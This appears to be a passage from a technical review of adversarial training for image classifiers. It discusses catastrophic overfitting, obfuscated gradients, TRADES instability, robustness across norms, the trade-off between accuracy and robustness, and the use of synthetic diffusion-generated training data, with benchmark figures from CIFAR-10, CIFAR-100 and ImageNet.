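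Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the event more closely. Pan retrained a network with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the data. Weights saved every 25 batches showed that the drop took about 75 batches. In a run with checkpoints every 100 batches, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The training attack had stopped working, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

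Throughout this, the robustness of the running average of the weights stayed at 44–46%. Pan then measured both losses along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. Training therefore does almost nothing to steer the network away from the collapsed weights, and nothing to bring it back afterwards.

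Weak tests also fail to detect the collapse. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% as accuracy under the ten-step attack fell. The only useful warning was a decline in the similarity between attack directions over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop. Statistics recorded once per pass through the data gave no consistent signal.

To remedy this, Pan checks PGD accuracy on held-out images after each pass and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped too far below its best value. Pan applied this to a one-step method that also penalises differences between outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the method collapsed in half of its runs without the reset and in none of four runs with it. Average AutoAttack accuracy with the reset was 50.45%, practically level with PGD and weight averaging. On CIFAR-100, the method with the reset beat multi-step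 training by 0.25 points using roughly half the computation.

However, the reset does not work for plain FGSM training. Pan finds that the weights there drift persistently in one direction and eventually pull the average with them. This is a problem for the explanation, because the argument for resetting assumes a drift with no preferred direction, while the detailed measurements come from plain FGSM training. Pan shows convincingly that the training loss barely reflects the collapse, but it is less clear why the weights move that way.

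Other recent work looks for the cause in what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular output. In this account, one-step attacks explore too few directions, and the network learns to treat their perturbations as triggers. PGD produces more varied responses and avoids this. Limiting the size of the weights helped only partly, and the collapse could return at any point in training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. The same loss accompanies robust overfitting, a more gradual decline in robust accuracy on test data that also affects PGD training.

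## Does adversarial training protect against attacks it was not trained on?

Wang and colleagues expected that adversarial training would not protect against attacks it was not trained on, since no training set can cover an unlimited number of adversarial examples. On this view, training protects a network against the examples it has seen and others close to them, and the defender has to retrain it whenever somebody finds a new one. They added that adversarial training depends on fast ways of making adversarial examples, which are just as useful to attackers.

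Their MNIST experiment used two networks, A and B, and a second version of each trained on FGSM examples. An attacker who wants to fool the trained version of A can compute the changes on any of the four networks. These were its error rates:

| Test digits | Error of the FGSM-trained network A |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.13% |
| Changes computed on ordinary B | 16.33% |
| Changes computed on ordinary A | 25.06% |
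| Changes computed on trained B | 57.15% |
| Changes computed on trained A itself | 78.10% |

An ordinary network misclassified 89.81% of adversarial digits. Adversarial training helped a great deal against changes computed on ordinary networks, but only a little against changes computed on the trained network itself.

This less clearly supports the argument about coverage, because every attack in the table is FGSM, so the network failed on the kind of example its training should have covered. Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM-trained MNIST network misclassified only 17.9% of the FGSM digits computed on itself. It did slightly worse on digits computed on another network, which Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, interpret as an early hint of a different problem. Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern, and they do not state how large their changes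 were. The 78.10% figure is probably a poor guide to FGSM training in general.

### What a low worst-case loss guarantees

The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues only has to cover the worst change within the budget, so training doesn't have to cover each attack separately. A network that withstands that change also withstands attacks nobody has invented yet, because every attack searches the same set of allowed changes. A network robust at one budget is also robust at every smaller one, because the larger budget allows all the changes that the smaller one does.

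The guarantee holds only if the training attack finds changes nearly as harmful as the worst in the allowed set, the model's loss stays low on new images, and the attacker uses only changes from that set. Mądry and colleagues could not prove that PGD finds the worst changes, and their conjecture about it covers only attacks that rely on gradients. They compare this limit to the one in cryptography, where a system counts as secure if it withstands every attacker with realistic computing power.

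### One-step training can weaken the attack instead

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) adversarially trained the image classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They trained it against a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class the network considers least likely. With changes of up to 16/255, training raised accuracy under this attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the trained network's 77.6% on clean images. But when they repeated the step many times with the same limit on changes, accuracy fell to 1.5%, against 0.7% for an undefended network. Under another repeated attack, which moves away from the correct class, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one (23.2% against 25.9%).

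Kurakin and colleagues were encouraged that repeated attacks transfer poorly between networks, because an outsider would then have to use one-step attacks, which their adversarially trained network seemed to resist. Tramèr and colleagues showed that the network was less resistant to one-step attacks computed on another network. It misclassified 26.6% of images when they computed the attack on the network itself, and 36.3% when they computed it on Inception v4, an undefended network of a related design.

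An attacker with the network's own gradients knows more than one without them, so should do at least as well. If the attacker without them does better, the gradients must be misleading. Researchers call such gradients obfuscated. They are useless to standard attacks, but the adversarial examples still exist.

As in catastrophic overfitting, the training loss can be low merely because the loss surface bends so sharply around each image that a single gradient step fails to find a harmful change. Tramèr and colleagues' measurements suggest that this happened to Inception v3. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a repeated attack could reach on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average size of the gradient also rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is evidence against a flatter loss surface as the explanation.

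They then designed an attack to get around the bend. It spends half of the budget on a random step, computes the gradient at the new point, and spends the other half along it:

x′ = x + (ε/2) · sign(random noise)

x″ = x′ + (ε/2) · sign(∇L at x′)

An attack that took a random step before a gradient step raised the trained network's error to 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for an attack with two gradient steps. For this network, a random direction was therefore a better first step than the gradient. Training on the random-step attack did not fix the problem. An MNIST network trained that way correctly classified more than 90% of examples from that attack, but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

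In their own proposal, Wang and colleagues wanted a network whose gradients cannot reach the input, but the Inception v3 case suggests that an attacker may not need good gradients.

Two other symptoms appeared in one-step training. Some networks did better on attacked images than on clean ones, as Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network later did. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking, and found that it vanished with attacks that did not use the correct label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even when the attack does not use the label, and suggests that the one-step direction can lower the loss of a network trained this way. Kurakin and colleagues also found that training at a single ε made a network robust only at that ε, which could not happen if training had found the worst changes. They recommended drawing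 a new ε at random for each image.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the training examples from other networks whose weights are already fixed, so the network being trained cannot influence how strong those examples are. For a larger classifier, Inception ResNet v2, this reduced the highest error under any of 20 transfer attacks to 27.0%, from 34.5% with ordinary one-step training. Clean error was about 20% in both cases. However, repeated white-box attacks succeeded about as often as before. A theorem bounds the error on a future transfer attack, but only if that attack is not much stronger on average than those used in training, so much of the coverage objection still applies.

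Other researchers have kept one-step training but changed the loss. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes three penalties that made networks trained on one-step attacks resist multi-step attacks too.

### Multi-step training has mostly held up

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on 7-step PGD. It correctly classified 50.0% of images under that attack and 45.8% with 20 steps. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when they increased the attack from 40 steps to 100 and used 20 random starts. When they computed the CIFAR-10 attack on a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was at least 64.2%. The attack worked better when computed on the network itself, as one would expect if the network's gradients are informative.

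In 2020, Croce and Hein ran a tougher test, AutoAttack, on networks from Mądry's group. Robust accuracy fell from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. These networks had not been trained on AutoAttack, yet they lost at most three points, while several other defences lost more than 30 in the same tests. The 2016 objection was wrong on this point, because a new attack within the budget does not necessarily require new training.

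### TRADES can look more robust than it is

Multi-step training can still produce obfuscated gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. They used TRADES with β = 3 and changed only the random seed. Two of the resulting networks compare as follows:

| Run | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
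|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Someone who tested only with PGD would choose the unstable network, even though it is about half as robust as the other. Square Attack uses no gradients, yet it did far more damage than PGD. Similarly, transferred examples did more damage to Inception v3 than examples made directly against it.

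The likely cause is that TRADES trains a network to shrink the difference between its outputs on clean and attacked images. A network can do this by becoming more stable or by developing a loss surface so rugged that the attack gets stuck. In some passes through the data, the unstable network classified its attacked training images better than the clean ones.

How often this happens depends heavily on the settings. Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight points. With batches of 256 images, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven at β = 3 and none at β = 6. On CIFAR-10, one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none at the higher values. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. Most of these experiments kept the learning rate constant. When it fell during training, all three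 runs at β = 3 were stable, but at β = 1 average accuracy was still 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should not fully trust plain TRADES as a baseline for problems with several classes, but their results seem to support a narrower warning. The settings where they saw the failure are some way from the usual CIFAR-10 recipe, which uses β around 5 and a decreasing learning rate, and AutoAttack detects the failure when it occurs.

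They also give a way to catch it during training. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the attacked image x′. After each pass through the data, they compute

ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

This is the amount by which the attack could still raise the loss if the loss were linear around x′. It is zero once every pixel that affects the loss has moved by the full budget in the direction that raises it, so a large value means the attack has failed to converge. When the value passes a threshold, they add random noise to the images in the next ten batches, which forces a large change in the weights. The repaired runs averaged 24.50% accuracy under PGD and 19.99% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the regular runs.

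### Larger budgets and other norms

The min-max guarantee does not apply outside the training budget, so only experiments can show how much protection remains there. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was at least as high at smaller budgets but dropped sharply just above 0.3.

The same network kept good accuracy under ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5, which it was not trained on, but there are reasons to doubt that it was this robust. Tramèr and colleagues point out that MNIST is unusual because rounding every pixel to black or white makes a network about as robust as adversarial training does. Rounding undoes small changes to black or white pixels, but an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 4.5 can push 81 pixels from 0 to the rounding threshold of 0.5. A network that has learned something like rounding would also have gradients close to zero at most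 pixels, and Mądry and colleagues ran this test only with PGD, which relies on gradients. Croce and Hein later found that the strongest single attack on the group's MNIST network under the ℓ∞ norm was Square Attack, the only one in their set that does not use gradients.

CIFAR-10 offers better evidence. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, each number moves by about 2.3/255, well within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If the attacker puts the whole change into fewer than 254 of the numbers, at least one must move by more than 8/255. Training for ℓ∞ therefore covers only part of the ℓ2 set.

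Huang and colleagues tested networks with AutoAttack in both norms, though the networks were trained only against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. The WideResNets in the table are a common family of image classifiers, and the two numbers in each name give the network's depth and width. ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ = 8/255 | ℓ2 = 0.5 |
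|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62% | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% | 72.00% |
| ViT-B/2 with Huang and colleagues' method | 50 million | 95.13% | 72.03% | 73.68% |

Much of the protection carries over, but networks trained for ℓ2 generally do better. Five that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 scored between 66.09% and 72.91% at the same ℓ2 budget, and the 20 models on RobustBench's ℓ2 track average 76.36%, according to Bunzel. The WideResNet without synthetic images scores below all five of the 2020 networks. The best network in the table beats all five but is still below the RobustBench average, despite its 50 million extra images. These networks differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate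 the effect of training for the wrong norm, but the loss looks like at least a few points.

Improving robustness in one norm does not always improve it in the other. The larger WideResNet with 50 million synthetic images beats the smaller one with 20 million by more than three points under ℓ∞, but is half a point worse under ℓ2. The differences are larger on ImageNet, where Huang and colleagues trained for ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. Without synthetic images, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) beat a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) by about 2 points under ℓ∞ (51.62% to 49.40%), but by 13 points under ℓ2 changes of size 2 (53.26% to 40.01%). Adding synthetic images raised the transformer's ℓ∞ accuracy to 54.88% but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy to 50.75%.

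Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that networks that resist changes spread across the whole image may be much weaker against sparse ones. The available benchmarks do not cover sparse attacks, which use the ℓ0 norm or the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes). Even within one norm, the ranking of defences depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places from their rank at RobustBench's standard setting.

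### Training for several norms at once

A defender who expects several kinds of change can train against all of them. The simplest approach is to attack each training image separately in every norm and average the losses. Multi steepest descent, a comparison method in *Generalist++* (2025), instead builds a single adversarial example for each image, choosing at each step the norm that raises the loss most.

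Training on several attacks gives extra protection but takes more computation and lowers robust accuracy. Three separate ten-step attacks take about 60 forward-pass equivalents per training iteration, compared with 20 for one attack. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that training on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together lowered robust test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although more training data helped. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because allowing a larger set of changes to the input cannot improve a given network's worst-case accuracy.

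Reported scores can hide this trade-off. *Generalist++* defines "union robustness" as the average of AutoAttack accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, but an attacker free to choose either norm needs only one attack to work. For the WideResNet without synthetic images, the average would be 58.8%. At most 55.27% of images can be classified correctly under both attacks, since that is the accuracy under ℓ∞ alone. If the two attacks fool entirely different images, the figure is only 32.93%.

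### Rotations, stickers and bad weather

Some changes fit none of these budgets. Shifting a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, a change of 1 where the MNIST budget allows 0.3. A rotation can do the same along every edge. A sticker that covers 5 × 5 pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph alters 75 numbers, three per pixel. If each changes from 0 to 1, the ℓ2 distance is about 8.7, more than 17 times the usual budget. Fog and blur, which involve no attacker, can also change many pixels by far more than 8/255.

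Adversarial training within a small pixel budget gives no guarantee against any of these. A defender could redefine the allowed changes as, for example, all rotations of up to 30 degrees, and train against the worst of them. But the defender has to think of rotations first, and nobody can list every change that leaves a picture recognisable to a person. Wang and colleagues' objection still largely applies here. Mądry and colleagues treated the ℓ∞ budget as a stand-in for visual similarity, and named more comprehensive measures as an important direction for research.

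## What does adversarial training achieve, and what does it cost in accuracy and data?

The best adversarially trained networks now correctly classify about three quarters of CIFAR-10 images under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, compared with 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network. The RobustBench leaderboard documents most of this improvement. Where an attack stronger than AutoAttack has since reduced a network's accuracy further, the table below uses the lower figure. The table's last row comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* by Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), which is not on the leaderboard.

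| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10, PGD training | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
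| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 50 million synthetic | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Most of the progress since 2020 has come from networks trained with extra images. Among leaderboard networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, the best had reached 57.14% by October 2020, and the best today, from 2024, scores 58.09%. New losses, attacks and training schedules added about one point in those four years, while the best networks with extra images gained nearly eight, though some of them were also larger.

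### A record that did not last

Bunzel's comparison ranks a network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 first, with 75.28% robust accuracy, but that figure is no longer valid. MeanSparse is a component that engineers add to a network after adversarial training to suppress small variations in its internal signals. It seemed to raise the robust accuracy of the 2024 network in the table from 73.71% to 75.28%. However, it also interferes with the gradients that an attack needs. When evaluators used a smooth approximation of the component to compute those gradients, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without it.

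MeanSparse's apparent gains also disappeared under the stronger attack in two other cases. On a modified WideResNet-70-16, MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the stronger attack reduced it to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the same network without MeanSparse. The leaderboard's highest remaining figure for CIFAR-10 is therefore the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks their network first.

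Wu and colleagues' 74.97% appears to be the highest AutoAttack figure that still holds, although it comes from their own evaluation. Longer training raised the network's score from 72.17% after 2,000 passes through the data to 74.97% after 10,000. If a pass means 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, 10,000 passes at the speed they report would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

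### ImageNet

On ImageNet, researchers usually test with half the budget, 4/255. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 47.60% robust accuracy for a transformer called XCiT-L12, and estimates that adversarial training lowered its networks' clean accuracy by about ten points. When trained with one attack step per image, XCiT-L12 had scored only 43.78% under AutoAttack, lower than a smaller model in the same family, despite scoring higher than that model under PGD. Training with two attack steps per image fixed this problem.

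Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small design choices affect robustness considerably. Networks were more robust when a few convolutional layers, which scan the image with small overlapping filters, replaced the stage that cuts it into patches. The improvement was especially large against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which the networks had not seen in training.

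The 30 ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison average 46.69% robust accuracy. The highest robust accuracy is 62.12%, from a Swin-L transformer with 78.80% clean accuracy. That network also uses MeanSparse, so its true robustness is probably lower, given the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results.

### How robustness can conflict with accuracy

Networks trained on adversarial images usually make more mistakes on ordinary ones. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a classification task where no amount of data or computing power could prevent this.

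Each input in the example has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the 900 weak features is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. One weak feature alone barely helps predict the label, but the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will learn to rely on the weak features.

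An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.1 to −0.1, which reduces the accuracy of the classifier that averages them to 0.13%. A change this small can't flip the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No cleverer classifier can have both kinds of accuracy. An attacked input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Since the classifier must treat the two alike, a correct answer on one is a mistake on the other. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean error is δ, it follows that

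robust accuracy ≤ pδ/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

### Is the conflict unavoidable?

The example depends on an attack that changes which class is the best guess. After the attacker shifts the weak features, almost all of them indicate the other class, so anyone who saw only the altered input would be right to guess that class. The alternating strips that Zhang and colleagues used to illustrate the trade-off also depend on such an attack, because the attacker can push an input into a strip where a different label is correct.

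The usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that no change within the budget alters the true class. If this holds for every image, a classifier that always gave the true class would have perfect clean and robust accuracy, so any conflict between the two in practice would come from the network, the data or the training method. On CIFAR-10 the assumption holds for most images but not all, since a small human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that about a tenth of strongly attacked images no longer fit their labels.

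In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang, Lin and colleagues attribute part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy to how researchers define robust error. Their results show little reconciliation, as the new definition seems to have traded a little robustness for a little accuracy. On RobustBench, their WideResNet-70-16 trained with one million synthetic images has 89.01% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy. Another group's network with the same architecture and number of synthetic images has 88.54% clean and 64.20% robust accuracy.

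There is better evidence in Wu and colleagues' experiments with TRADES, where the setting β controls how heavily training penalises unstable answers. In Zhang and colleagues' original tests, raising β from 1 to 5 bought six points of robustness for five points of clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, ViT-B/2, with 50 million synthetic images:

| Setting of β | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
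|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| AutoAttack accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Raising β above 3 lowers both clean accuracy and robustness. Below 3, there is still a small trade-off, in which raising β lowers clean accuracy by nearly a point and increases robustness by less than a tenth of a point. The steep trade-off in the early experiments was therefore not a fixed property of CIFAR-10. The table doesn't show whether a network can become robust without losing clean accuracy, because every figure comes from a network trained on attacked images.

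Another approach is to combine two classifiers. MixedNUTS blends the outputs of an accurate but fragile network with those of a robust one, and reaches 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. The 2023 WideResNet in the first table, which also used 50 million synthetic images, has about two points lower clean accuracy and one point higher robust accuracy.

### Measuring the cost against ordinary networks

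Papers on adversarial training normally report a network's clean and robust accuracy, but not what an ordinary network would have scored. Bunzel added this comparison in VanillaBench for 186 networks from RobustBench. The change in clean accuracy is each network's clean accuracy minus that of a reference network.

Choosing the reference is the hard part. Bunzel uses several, including the best ordinary network on record, the median one, the best available when the robust network came out, and an ordinary network with the same architecture. The matched architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel found a match for 184 of the 186 networks, but 94 of those are proxies, meaning that the reference has a related architecture and not the same one. The mean differences, in percentage points, are:

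| Track | Networks | Matched architecture | Exact matches only | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −7.59 | −7.92 | −12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −3.50 | −4.04 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −17.47 | −13.96 | −29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 | −8.52 | −17.88 |

The last column is weak evidence about adversarial training, because the best ordinary ImageNet network, CoCa, reaches its 91.0% accuracy after training on billions of additional images. Bunzel's second set of references is meant to exclude such networks, using the source leaderboard's label for extra data. But this filter doesn't change the best reference on any track, and CoCa is still the ImageNet reference, so the filter can't be working as intended.

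Averages over whole tracks also mix old networks with new ones. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks include four with robust accuracy below 2%, and one with a mathematical guarantee but only 44.73% clean accuracy. A well-trained recent network loses much less clean accuracy. The 2023 WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million synthetic images has 92.44% clean accuracy, which is 3.6 points below Bunzel's reference with the same architecture (96.00%) and 2.3 points below the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench (94.78%).

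On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues' robust transformer has 82.45% clean accuracy, compared with 80.75% for Bunzel's ordinary WideResNet-28-10. This doesn't show that adversarial training improved accuracy, because the robust network had 20 million extra images and the ordinary ones didn't. A fair test would train the same transformer on the same real and synthetic images with and without adversarial training, but no VanillaBench baseline does that.

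Adversarial training still seems to reduce accuracy most on CIFAR-100. The ten most robust networks there average 74.87% clean accuracy, compared with 93.65% for the ten most robust on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so there are more ways for a small change to produce a wrong answer, and it has only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10.

Some researchers combine clean and robust accuracy into one score, which can mislead. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which proposes a method for easing the trade-off, compares methods by the mean of the two. One of these methods, SOVR, has 52.10% clean and 24.30% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, for a mean of 38.20%. An ordinary network of similar size has 72.92% clean accuracy by Bunzel's figures, so its mean would still be 36.46% if an attack fooled it on every image. *Robust Alignment* also reports the harmonic mean, which would be zero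 for that network, while Bunzel declines to combine the two accuracies.

### Why robust training needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that training a robust model can take many more examples than training an accurate one, even for a very simple problem.

Suppose each input has 10,000 values. Each value is +1 for the positive class or −1 for the negative class, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single training example from the positive class is enough for an accurate classifier. The classifier uses the example's values as weights, multiplies each weight by the corresponding value of a new input, and takes the sign of the total. For a new positive input, the total averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the sign is right more than 99.9% of the time.

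An attacker who can change each input value by 0.5 can move the weighted total by 0.5 times the sum of the weights' sizes. When the weights come from one noisy training example, their average size is about 4.07, so the attacker can move the total by more than 20,000, and robust accuracy is practically zero. Averaging ten training examples cancels much of the noise and reduces the weights' average size to about 1.51. The attacker can then move the total by only about 7,500, and robust accuracy rises to about 99.6%.

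Noise in the weights barely reduces clean accuracy, because it is unrelated to the noise in the input and their effects mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can change the input so that all the errors in them add up. Schmidt and colleagues proved that for a family of problems like this one, a single example is enough for clean accuracy, but the number of examples that any learning method needs to become robust grows roughly as ε²√d, where d is the number of values in each input.

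The √d appears because the noise in their problems grows with d, so it is not an argument for dimensionality reduction. Discarding some of the 10,000 values in the example above would not help, because with one training example, each value adds 1 to the total on average and the attacker can use it to subtract about 2, however many values remain.

### Robust overfitting

The effects of a data shortage also appear during training. After a while, a network's robust accuracy on test images starts to fall, even though its loss on attacked training images keeps decreasing and its clean accuracy holds steady. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) drew attention to this effect, which researchers now call robust overfitting. Ordinary image classifiers can usually train for much longer without comparable harm.

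The simplest remedy is to stop training early. A common method sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them with 40-step PGD after each pass through the data, and keeps the network that does best on them. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues reached 53.42% on CIFAR-10 using plain PGD training, compared with 53.08% for TRADES. Their network was wider, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that some of TRADES' apparent advantage over Mądry and colleagues' 44.04% came from when training stopped.

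With enough images, the decline in robust accuracy during long training largely disappears. Wu and colleagues did not stop training early or set any images aside. Their ViT-B/2's robust accuracy rose from 71.31% after 2,000 passes to 72.52% after 6,000, by which point the robust accuracy of a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone would have been falling for a long time.

### Photographs without labels

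Extra images are useful even without labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it to predict labels for 500,000 unlabelled photographs, and then trained a robust network on both sets. Some predicted labels were wrong, but much of what a robust network has to learn is to give the same answer before and after a small change to an image, and a penalty like the one in TRADES can train it to do that without a correct label.

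The clearest measurement of the effect of extra photographs comes from two WideResNet-70-16 networks on RobustBench, both from the same 2020 paper. Adding the photographs raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. This is evidence against the idea that every gain in robustness reduces accuracy.

### Generated images

Researchers who lack more photographs can generate images with a diffusion model. The model learns to remove noise from images, then produces new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Zekai Wang, Tianyu Pang and colleagues used a recent diffusion model to make up to 50 million CIFAR-10 images for *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). The model can generate an image of a requested class, so each image comes with a label. Synthetic images made up four fifths of each training batch,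 and the rest were real.

A WideResNet-28-10 trained with one million synthetic images reached 63.35% robust accuracy. Training for twice as long raised this to 63.96%. With 20 million images and even longer training, it reached 67.31%.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images when training a ViT-B/2 for 1,000 passes. They tested it with 40-step PGD, which is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack:

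| Synthetic share | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

A network trained only on synthetic images scored 17 points higher on each measure than one trained only on real photographs. Transformers overfit small datasets badly, which exaggerates the gap, but adding real photographs to a large synthetic set brought almost no improvement.

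This is odd, because the diffusion model was trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues emphasise image quality. They generated images with between 5 and 20 denoising steps and scored them by FID, which measures how much the statistics of synthetic images differ from those of real ones. FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst set to 1.65 for the best, and networks trained on better images reached a lower loss with the same computation. Huang and colleagues doubt that quality is the most important factor. They point to evidence that synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones, which might help a network to learn simpler features. Both could be right, because Bartoldson and colleagues show that bad images hurt training but don't show that good images help because they are realistic.

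The images are easy to collect, but training on them takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network trained on 300 million of them, 6,000 for every photograph in the original training set, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

### Borrowing the generator's internal features

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a diffusion model's internal features, and not only the images it generates, could help a classifier resist attacks. To remove noise from an image, the model has to compute features that withstand the noise, and such features might also withstand an attack. A simple classifier built on these features resisted small changes to an image better than an ordinary network did, but it was much less robust than an adversarially trained network against larger ones.

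Their method, diffusion representation alignment, uses those features as an extra target during adversarial training:

1. Attack the classifier to get an altered image x̂, as usual.
2. Add a little noise to the original image, feed it to the frozen diffusion model along with the correct class, and read off the features from the middle of the model.
3. Pass the classifier's features for x̂ through a small additional network, called a projection head, so that the two sets of features can be compared.
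4. Train the classifier and the projection head to make the two sets more similar, while also reducing the ordinary adversarial training loss.

The combined loss is

L = L_AT − λ · cos(projected classifier features, diffusion features)

where L_AT is the adversarial training loss and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Huang and colleagues set λ to 1.2 after a search on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 they used the same diffusion model that had generated the synthetic images, so the method required no new data.

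| Network | Synthetic images | Clean, before and after | AutoAttack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
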